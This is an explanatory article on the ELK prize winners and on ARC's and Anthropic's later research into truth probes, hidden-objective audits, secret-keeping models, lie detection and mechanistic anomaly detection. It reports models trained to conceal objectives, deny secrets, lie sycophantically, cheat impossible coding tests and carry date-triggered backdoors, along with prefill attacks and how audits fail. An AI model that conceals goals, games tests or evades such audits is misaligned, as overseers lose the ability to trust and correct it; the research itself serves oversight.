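| Stefan Schouten | Make the reporter useful to another AI | Schouten and colleagues | No |
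| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Make the reporter useful to another AI | *Implicit meta-learning* and *Fresh in memory* | No |

None of the five papers cites the contest, and none uses the strategy that won its author a prize. Li and colleagues say they follow CCS in eliciting latent knowledge from activations, so they adopted the name of the problem along with the method. Farquhar and colleagues have the closest connection to ARC. They cite the ELK report to explain why reading a model's knowledge would be useful, and they thank Paul Christiano for comments or conversations.

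Some winners cited other winners' later work. Schouten's paper cites Patel's and Varma's, and Krasheninnikov's 2023 paper cites Varma's. But they cited these papers as research on language models, which by then had a large literature. The papers by Patel and Schouten don't mention the contest, so only the two names and the shared subject connect them to the winners.

### What have tests of truth probes found since?

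Since 2025, researchers have trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on another, to test a modest version of the hope that honesty carries over from easy cases to hard ones. They usually measure success by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for three models generally did not carry over to new tasks, although some pairs of tasks were more alike than others. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) similarly found, without training any probes, that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles.

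One reason is that a probe may learn something other than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on these but got sentences with "not" backwards, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, they worked on both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had proposed that success with negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues showed that it also depends on the layer.

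They found that probes were reliable mainly for facts the model could recall. When the model had to count cities in a list or do arithmetic, the truth direction appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts worked much less well. This is discouraging for ELK because the important questions there are likely to involve a lot of computation.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model has no general truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but almost all of them failed when Llama-3.3-70B lied to please the user.

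To produce these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to agree with the user. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, while a probe trained on all the kinds, including sycophantic lies, did well. So there is a direction that covers both sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods, but ordinary true and false statements were not enough to find it.

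Sycophantic lying is probably the closest thing to the human simulator in recent tests, because the model gives the answer that a person already believes. Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make these lies harder to detect. Probes trained on other truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version of the model before that training and 0.62 in the version after it. Researchers could fix this by adding labeled examples of sycophancy, but only where they already know the right answer.

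Tests on deception gave similar results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of five probes scored perfectly on data like their training data, but the best score on two unfamiliar datasets combined was 0.722. Most of the drop came from one of them, in which the model lied while playing a role. An earlier probe had scored 0.964 on that dataset with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so probes may work better on larger models.

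*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes that to find out what a probe measures, researchers need cases in which the possible targets disagree, such as the reviews Alice gets wrong in the test with her. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies this idea to the beliefs of past eras. The direction separating what people in an era believed from what they considered false was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so in those models a truth probe was not just detecting what people once thought. The probe could still be tracking how likely or coherent a statement sounds, a concern for which the paper cites Schouten and colleagues.

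## How did the top first-round winner come to test models for hidden knowledge?

Sam Marks was a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded him $20,000, the largest prize of the first round. He now leads a team at Anthropic that examines what models compute to look for lies and hidden aims. In much of his recent work, he tests whether researchers can uncover what a model has learned to hide. This is close to the question ARC asked in 2022, but he hasn't used his prize-winning strategy to pursue it.

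### From number theory to language models

For his doctorate, Samuel Marks studied p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology, both unrelated to machine learning. According to his academic page, he finished the degree in May 2023 and then became a postdoctoral researcher in interpretability under David Bau at Northeastern University.

He had begun writing about AI safety before that. On 27 April 2022, ten weeks after the contest closed, Marks published a short post on what a solution to ELK would make possible. A predictor good enough to forecast human behavior presumably contains a model of what people want. If researchers could extract that knowledge, they might turn it into a goal for another AI. Marks didn't expect this to work, because he doubted anyone could extract something as complicated as human values. He thought narrow questions, such as whether someone had tampered with a sensor,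 were more realistic targets. A reader pointed out that an AI trained on a good goal may still learn to pursue something else in unfamiliar situations, and Marks replied that he hadn't fully appreciated this.

That summer he joined the mentoring program MATS, whose profile *Sam Marks* lists him in its first full-scale cohort. The cohort's 31 fellows had seven mentors, some of them from ARC, and spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. The prize may have helped him get in, but he may also have entered the contest because he already wanted to change fields. Neither his academic page nor his MATS profile mentions the contest.

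A second profile, MATS's *Samuel Marks*, describes the aim of his Anthropic team, Cognitive Oversight. The team wants to judge an AI by whether "there's anything suspicious about the cognitive processes" behind its behavior, rather than by whether the behavior looks good. One problem the team works on is detecting lies that are hard to spot from a model's inputs and outputs alone.

### Two classifiers with the same answers

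Marks's early work on language models included *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), written with the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper reported that true and false statements have a linear structure in a model's activations. But a probe trained on statements that people labeled could be tracking what a well-informed person believes instead of what is true.

In 2024, Marks posed this difficulty as a separate problem. Suppose two classifiers give identical answers on all the data that people can label, but only one works as intended. Researchers have to work out which one it is. They can look at the classifiers' activations, but they have no labels for any case where the two disagree. In ELK, for example, one classifier judges whether a statement is true and the other judges whether smart humans would think so.

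Marks and colleagues solved an easy case in their work on sparse feature circuits. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to build a classifier that told professors from nurses based on short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning either profession or gender. It mostly learned gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%.

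The researchers then tried to fix this without using the balanced set:

1. They trained sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features.
2. They found the 67 features that most affected the classifier's answers on the original biographies.
3. They looked at the text that activated each feature, and judged that 55 of the 67 were about gender.
4. They switched those 55 off.

Accuracy on profession rose to 89%, then to 93% after they retrained the last layer on the same flawed data. A classifier trained directly on balanced data did no better.

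The researchers had interpreted the features using general text, where gender and profession don't always go together, and one reader suspected that this gave them extra information. Marks thought the biographies alone would have been enough. A feature that is active on female pronouns looks like a gender feature, and it would be strange to suppose that it is active only when those pronouns refer to a nurse.

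But he expected the same procedure to fail at step 3 when applied to ELK. The bad classifier might contain a feature for "true according to smart humans", and nobody would know how to tell it from a feature for "true". Researchers would then face a question about the model's features that was as hard as the original one about its behavior.

Marks saw two ways forward. One was to interpret a feature by its role in the model's computation as well as by the text that activates it. The other was to look for problems where the bad classifier has to represent something obviously suspicious. In the SmartVault, for example, a reporter that describes what the cameras show always depends on information about the cameras, but an honest reporter doesn't have to. Marks thought solving tampering cases like this would be almost as useful as solving ELK in general. In the discussion of his proposal, he described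 it as an attempt to make progress on ELK or on special cases of it, his clearest public statement that he was still working on the contest's problem.

### Hiding an objective on purpose

In March 2025, Marks and many colleagues, including Adam Jermyn and Hoagy Cunningham, published the hidden-objective study. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in its training rewards, then trained it to conceal this objective. Teams who hadn't been told about the objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Marks co-authored, reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

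This arrangement gives researchers something they lacked in 2022, which is an answer to check against:

| | SmartVault | Planted secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the answer? | Possibly only the predictor | The researchers who trained the model |
| Who looks for it? | The vault's owner | Auditors who haven't been told |
| Can anyone score the result? | No | Yes |

ARC had objected to using a vault operator's inside knowledge to train the reporter. That objection doesn't apply to an audit, because the researchers use what they know only to score the auditors. But a planted secret is always something people understand. An audit can therefore show that a method finds what a model conceals, but not that it would find something no person could have worked out.

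A human audit also works only once, because the teams know the answer afterwards. Marks and colleagues therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. Their results are dated July 2025 on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. In December 2025, the blog announced a version of the hidden-objective model that anyone could use.

### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Marks was one of the project's two main advisers and helped develop the idea for one of its three kinds of model:

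| Model | What it hides | How it uses the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints in a guessing game |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt | Follows it, for instance by replying in Polish |
| User Gender | Whether the user is male or female | Adjusts its advice |

The word never appears in the Taboo model's training data, and nothing in the User Gender model's training data states the user's gender, so both models have to infer their secrets. The researchers checked that they had by giving them tasks that required the secret, and the models did about as well as an ordinary model that had been told the secret.

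A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. Some of its tools needed only the tested model's inputs and outputs. In a prefill attack, for example, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Other tools, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, read the model's activations. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and shows which words the model would produce if it stopped computing there.

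When the auditor asked directly about the secret, prefilling succeeded over 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of model, and so did a related attack in which the model writes the user's next message. Reading the activations also helped on those two, but less. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models, although prefilling did better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues explained that methods using activations gave weaker results because a model can refuse to answer without representing its secret, which leaves nothing for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders to detect. ARC's predictor was easier to read in this respect, because it couldn't forecast the tampered footage correctly without representing the tampering.

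### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

Researchers plant a secret by training a model on a small, specialized set of data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can make the secret unrealistically easy to read. They ran models on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the secret, before and after the specialized training, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

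δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They then added a multiple of δ to the trained model's activations while it generated text. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced a title about a cake-baking method.

They tested 33 models, including six Taboo models. An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Minder and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted to what all their training examples had in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made a model learn its intended lesson less well.

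The objection led Cywiński and colleagues to change their secret-keeping experiments. In an earlier draft, they had trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated conversations, which they later acknowledged had made the Taboo secrets unrealistically easy to read from activations. They retrained both kinds of model with at least ten times as many unrelated examples as examples about the secret. The retraining answers the objection reasonably well, because the new models still used their secrets. It can't rule out other artifacts, and they expected that secrets a model acquires through longer and more varied training might be spread more widely through its activations.

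It may be better to study models that already conceal something than to plant a secret in one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, a March 2026 paper listed in the bibliography *Samuel Marks*, uses models that their developers have censored.

A model trained to claim that the sky is green might know that the sky is blue and lie, but it might also come to believe what it says. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many models built to test lie detection haven't been shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so both successes and failures at detecting their lies are hard to interpret. They built 13 reasoning models and checked the models' hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. This criticism applies less to the tests on the secret-keeping models, because those models demonstrably use what they deny knowing.

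### Can training make a model confess?

In November 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of making models honest and detecting their lies, using 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. One method was to let a model answer a question, ask it whether it had been honest, and train it to admit any deception. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% in five settings that weren't part of the training, including three where the models had been explicitly trained to lie.

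Marks concluded that such training helps only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied. Teaching a model to say that elephants are larger than mice doesn't make it more honest if it already gives that answer. He cited a study in which another group trained a model to lie half the time and then to admit it. Without the training in lying, the training in admitting lies had almost no effect, because the model was already honest whenever the group asked.

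The Anthropic team also tried to create a separate part of the response that would always be honest. They marked it with special tags and never rewarded a lie inside it. They hoped that this part, like ARC's reporter, would have access to everything the model knows but no reason to mislead. But it lied about the same things as the rest of the response, even after the team had trained it to write in a different style. Training the model to be more honest everywhere worked at least as well. Marks still thought it should be possible to get the idea working, but no longer expected it to be easy.

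OpenAI researchers reported better results with a similar method, in which models write a confession after their answer. Marks doubted that the improvement came from greater honesty. He thought the confessions might just have become more thorough, since the model hadn't deliberately left anything out of them even before the training. The OpenAI researchers corrected some of his account, and he rewrote it. They thought he might be right, but that honesty could also have improved.

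Marks and the OpenAI researchers still disagreed about a model that learns to cheat a weak grader. The researchers expected it to confess far less accurately without confession training, while Marks weakly expected its confessions to get better as it learned to cheat. They agreed on an experiment that would help settle this, but OpenAI hadn't run it.

Anthropic researchers have continued this work. In April 2026, Marks co-authored a paper on introspection adapters, which train a language model to report what it learned during specialized training. Anthropic says the adapters also work on models trained in very different ways. Lie detection has been less successful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), a study Marks did not work on, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained models to recognize lies, but on unfamiliar kinds of lie the trained models barely beat models that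 had only been told what to look for.

### A model that answers questions about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something very close to the reporter that ARC had described. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in ordinary English, then answers the question. Marks and Owain Evans supervised the project.

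The oracle's prompt contains placeholders where the activations will go. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation from the model under study, the researchers replace h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes the added vector as long as h, whichever layer v came from.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. It answers questions about instructions given to the other model, such as what tone they specify. It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. It also predicts the words that came before or after the text whose activations it sees. The researchers can check all of these answers, so the training resembles the obvious plan in ARC's report, which is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it stays honest on hard ones.

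The secret-keeping models were harder cases. The oracle had never been given activations from a model with specialized training, but it found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. It scored 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, it also did at least as well as the best methods that used only inputs and outputs.

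An oracle could get many answers right without finding anything hidden, by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. This is called text inversion, and it is similar to human simulation. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it with models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracle received activations from a sentence that gave only a person's name, and had to name, for instance, the person's favorite food. For the open models, its accuracy rose from about 5% before training to about 14% after it. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the choice of training data made little difference there. The text doesn't contain the answers, so the oracle was extracting at least some of what the models had learned. But it was usually wrong, and it often gave an answer even when it had little evidence.

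*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate and identifies problems with two of the three kinds of training data. It recommends better example conversations, activations from several layers at once, and a stronger signal from the activations. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task that needs no labels.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

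By 2026 there were many tools for auditing a model but few models to compare them on. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56, giving each one of 14 behaviors. Some models subtly favor Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and others give only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. The researchers used two ways of planting each behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced four versions of each behavior.

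An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right:

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations where the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
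| Many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Activations shifted in an "honest" direction | 22.3% |

A second AI wrote the prompts for the three best tools. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. Shifting the activations did harm because the models began to confess to things they hadn't done, and the agent followed up on these confessions.

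Tools that read activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. One such model was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using sparse autoencoders and 14 using an activation oracle, but it found it in 15 using prefilled answers. For models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

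Useful evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Sparse autoencoders showed features related to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledged that their models might be easier to audit than ones whose bad behavior develops more gradually.

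These results fit poorly with the hope behind ELK, which was that reading a model's internals would reveal things its answers don't. So far, the best way to uncover a planted secret has usually been to find a prompt that gets the model to reveal it. That could change with models that are better at hiding secrets. Prompting would also not be enough if a model could express its knowledge only by imitating what people believe.

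### What happened to the continuity penalty?

Marks's contest entry would have penalized a reporter for giving very different answers about very similar activations. This penalty would suit an activation oracle. Researchers could change the activations slightly, ask the same question again and penalize a large change in the answer. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained their oracle to give the right answer to each example separately. The penalty doesn't appear in the work on sparse feature circuits, secret-keeping models or AuditBench either, and Marks has not publicly linked any of this research to his entry.

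*The Geometry of Truth* has the closest connection to the contest. ARC's counterexample to the continuity penalty was a predictor that stores opposite statements almost identically, and the geometry of real models' activations can show whether they do this. A direction that separates true statements from false ones is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that the gap between them is wide enough for the penalty to favor an honest reporter.

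## What did ARC work on after the contest, and what is a heuristic explanation?

After the contest, Mark Xu gave ARC perhaps a one-in-three chance of fully solving ELK in the worst case, and expected ARC to keep trying unless the core intuitions behind its approach failed. In November 2022, ARC released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a mathematics paper on how to estimate quantities that nobody can calculate exactly. ARC described this as an open problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK, and most of its research since then has grown out of it.

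### Estimating without a proof

Take three fair random bits, x, y and z, each of which is true half the time. The statement "x and y" is true 1/4 of the time, and so is "x and z". How often are both true? Someone who knows nothing else about the two statements might presume that they are independent and multiply:

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

Then a friend points out that x appears in both. The statements are true together exactly when all three bits are true, so the right answer is

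1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

The first estimate was reasonable until the friend supplied the missing fact. ARC wants an algorithm that can estimate the result of any calculation this way. Such an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, would take a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and return a best guess, which could change given further arguments. A heuristic explanation is an argument that makes the estimate accurate by pointing out structure in the calculation, such as the shared x. A neural network is a very long calculation, and the 2022 paper gives neural networks as the main reason for studying the subject.

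Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime about once in 190 tries. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, and large even numbers are never prime, so the estimate doubles to about 1 in 95. Taking account of division by 3, 5 and the other primes lowers it to about 1 in 145. This reasoning refines the estimate but doesn't prove it.

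General rules for this are hard to write down. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that the next argument will probably raise its estimate, its estimate should already be higher. The 2022 paper listed several other properties a good estimator should have, and left finding an estimator with all of them as an open problem.

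### The right picture for the wrong reason

ARC hoped to use heuristic explanations to notice when the SmartVault's camera shows a diamond for an unusual reason. This is mechanistic anomaly detection. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Collect many ordinary cases in which the footage looks good.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal computation, of why it looks good.
3. For each new case, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the footage, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

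Suppose that two cameras film the pedestal, and each shows a diamond in half of a large set of cases. They always agree, so both show a diamond in half of the cases, rather than the quarter expected if they were independent. They agree because they are filming the same diamond, which is the shared x in this example. If a thief takes the diamond and fakes both feeds, the feeds still agree, but the part of the predictor that normally accounts for their agreement represents an empty pedestal. The alarm goes off because the usual explanation no longer holds.

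The detector only has to identify when something other than the usual cause produced the footage. It doesn't have to find the predictor's representation of the diamond or translate it into human terms, which the reporter was meant to do. But a new lamp in the room might also change how the footage is produced, so a useful detector would need to distinguish tampering from harmless changes.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a progress report from 2025, describes how this could fit into training. Let C be 1 if a careful investigation finds the model's output catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the output looks safe for an unusual reason. Developers would train the model to minimize the average of

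max{C, A}

The model would then do badly if it caused a visible catastrophe or if it hid one. The plan assumes the investigation is good enough that the model could fool it only on purpose. In the vault, this means cameras that the AI can't fool by accident.

### Measuring surprise

ARC at one point described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, the use of proofs to check software. It also needed a way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and proposed scoring them by "surprise accounting", which adds the length of an explanation, in bits, to the surprise that remains once one accepts it.

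For example, suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If its answers were coin flips, this would be a surprise of 1,000 bits. An explanation that takes 200 bits to write and makes the correct answers certain reduces the total to 200 bits. An explanation that lists all 1,000 answers is itself 1,000 bits long, so it does not reduce the total.

This work rests on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, after a phrase of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The principle is that if a calculation does something that would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence, there must be a reason for it. For example, a reversible circuit shuffles its possible inputs, so no two inputs give the same output. A circuit that acts on three bits can shuffle its eight inputs in 40,320 ways, so a random shuffle would have a 1 in 40,320 chance of leaving every input unchanged. The chance is far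 smaller for circuits that act on more bits, and anyone who found one that left every input unchanged would look for a pattern in its design.

ARC turned this into a conjecture about computers. Roughly, an efficient program should be able to recognize every circuit with a certain very unlikely property, given a suitable hint about each one, while rejecting most random circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggested using random neural networks instead of circuits. They proved that a very wide random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if its activation function, the rule applied to each neuron, is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common activation function, averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only after that amount is subtracted.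 Independence matters because an odd pattern in correlated outputs might not be much of a coincidence.

ARC also studied backdoors, in which an attacker changes a model so that it misbehaves only on a secret trigger. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power poses a similar problem. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gave the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could run it on any number of inputs from earlier years and see nothing wrong. Failures that are very rare in testing can also become much more common once people use the model in new situations.

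Hilton, one of the 2022 winners, and his colleagues at ARC tried several ways of estimating the probability of such rare events in language models with one to four layers. Methods that extrapolated from the models' activations did better than ordinary random sampling, but importance sampling did best. It looks for inputs that are likely to cause the rare event, then corrects the estimate for that selection. This was a mixed result for ARC, because importance sampling still relies on running the model rather than explaining it.

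### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's average output at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* describes this as the first real benchmark for ARC's estimates. Previously, ARC had no agreed way to decide when a method was good enough.

The advantage of understanding a network is clearest for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see the catastrophe once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million inputs, or about three million in total, and multiply the results.

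ARC calls its general hypothesis the matching sampling principle. For any network there should be a short explanation that lets an estimator do as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. If the tester draws 1/ε² random inputs, the average squared error is

ε² × (variance of the network's output)

The estimator has to do at least this well in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. ARC requires the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

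The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", the word ARC now prefers to "heuristic". ARC has no exact definition, but the main rule is that the estimator must never assume that unchecked behavior resembles checked behavior. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and so has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a simple argument gives 0 as an estimate of its average output. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep 0 as its estimate for the unchecked inputs, which makes the average 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until someone gave it a reason why those inputs should behave like the 100 it tried.

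A deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone checks, so ARC wants to find the reason for good behavior rather than infer from many examples that there must be one.

ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps just as hard to understand, whereas most interpretability research aims for an account that people can read. Another algorithm would use ARC's explanations to produce estimates. ARC hopes to build each explanation alongside the network, updating it at every training step. If this took as much computation as the training, it would double the total computation, which ARC would consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

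In 2025, ARC reported that it could match sampling on some mathematical problems, such as finding how often a random point lies on the correct side of many randomly placed boundaries. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives methods for this problem and for two classic counting problems from computer science.

### Reading a network's average from its weights

ARC's strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a function such as ReLU to the results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes how to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running the network.

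The method, cumulant propagation, dates from the 2022 paper. Cumulants are statistics that describe how quantities vary, alone and together. The simplest are the mean, the variance and the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example with three bits, let A be 1 when "x and y" is true and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for "x and z". Then

average of A × B = (average of A × average of B) + covariance of A and B

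1/8 = 1/16 + 1/16

The presumption of independence gives the first 1/16, and the covariance gives the second. In a network, the algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, uses them to estimate those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. Tracking relationships among three or more neurons can make it more accurate but takes more computation.

ARC proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, its method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. It also tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The method beat sampling over a wide range of computation limits, and in some cases needed less than 1/100 as much arithmetic to reach the same error. It often took longer to run, though, because ARC had not tried to make the code efficient on real hardware.

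The advantage was even greater for rare events. A tester with enough computation to draw a million samples, for example, learns almost nothing about events much rarer than one in a million. ARC's method could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times lower than that limit with an error of less than 30%.

ARC also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another. This did not work better than ordinary training, but it showed that developers could in principle train a network using a mechanistic estimate. Such training might prevent a disaster that does not appear in any sample.

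All of these networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing and could have no hidden knowledge. The algorithm starts by treating each layer's activations as roughly normally distributed and tracks the simplest departures from that. Training can make much more complicated departures important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which ARC has not yet completed, is to update the explanation after each step of training.

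### A contest with a scoreboard

In 2026, ARC opened another contest. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asked entrants to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs as accurately as possible with a fixed amount of compute. ARC hoped such methods would eventually reveal whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. In a footnote, ARC described its earlier prizes as either "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

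This time a computer measured each entry's error, so ARC didn't have to look for counterexamples. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use language models. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but admitted that its own method failed in deeper networks.

The networks in the first main round, which opened in June, had 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods in that round tended to be variations on sampling. The organizers made the networks for the second round four times as wide and half as deep, partly to give ARC's kind of method a better chance. The first round offered $50,000 in prizes, and the second, which closed on 17 October, offered $100,000.

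*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of published entries, explains why depth was a problem. One entrant found that when ARC's method tracked relationships among up to three neurons, it was 46 times better than sampling at four layers but only 1.3 times better at 32, where it was also unstable. Small errors in the estimated averages persist and accumulate from layer to layer. A version that tracked groups of four neurons ran out of memory at 32 layers on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

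Mechanistic estimates were still useful for correcting a sampler. Given the true average of some neurons in the middle of the network, an estimator can measure how unrepresentative a sample is and adjust the final answer. One entrant improved on sampling by a factor of 2.39 this way. However, the teams at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing, so they may have used a method the survey doesn't cover.

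These results show that ARC's best method had not yet reached its goal for deep networks, even those with random weights. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that a good enough estimator exists.

### What ARC still can't do

ARC researcher Michael Winer described the remaining problems in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026), speaking for himself and not for the organization. He wrote that ARC doesn't have a good way to describe the structure that training creates, or "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understands. He thought continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

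ARC currently guesses that structure is a kind of compression. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, has a huge number of weights. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed could recreate those weights. But it would have to repeat the whole training run, so it is far too slow to serve as an explanation. Winer suggested that an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

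The problem is hard even for tiny networks. ARC has released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32. One reader claims to have explained several of the others directly from their weights, including one with 432 parameters, but has kept the code private.

The scrambling argument ARC used against contest entries in 2022 is also a problem for ARC's own program. Winer said ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone scrambled a network's weights in this way. ARC's answer is to watch the network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms, before anything can hide it.

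*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of a series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, raises a different difficulty, which is that an efficient explanation could leave out a network's plan to deceive people. An explanation has limited space and should concentrate on whatever makes the network perform well, but such a plan might contribute nothing to performance in training. ARC needs explanations that always include the plan without also including every other detail that doesn't affect performance. In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC replied that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of the questions in the discussion, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

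Real data pose another problem because some facts about them, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, can't be deduced from first principles. ARC therefore plans to learn about the world from samples, but about the model only from its weights. ARC's reason is that training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world to do so. Winer said that ARC had spent very little time on this problem, but had recently broken it down into well-defined technical questions.

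He was most doubtful about mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the program closest to the contest's vault problem. Nobody had turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He couldn't explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the idea was "mostly on the back burner" while they tried to explain why models perform well. His outline of ARC's plan lists it as optional.

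A reader commenting on the forum copy of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked many of ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious program. The reader thought ARC should test the assumptions behind statistical analyses of networks, in closer contact with other interpretability researchers, instead of seeking a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since it began working on heuristic explanations.

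### Christiano's return

Paul Christiano, who led ARC during the contest, later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026, he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was coming back as executive director and that Hilton would stay on as vice president of research. At the time, Christiano was also working for the US government one day a week. In September, he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano, 2026). He was still head of ARC in November, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Paul Christiano* (2026).

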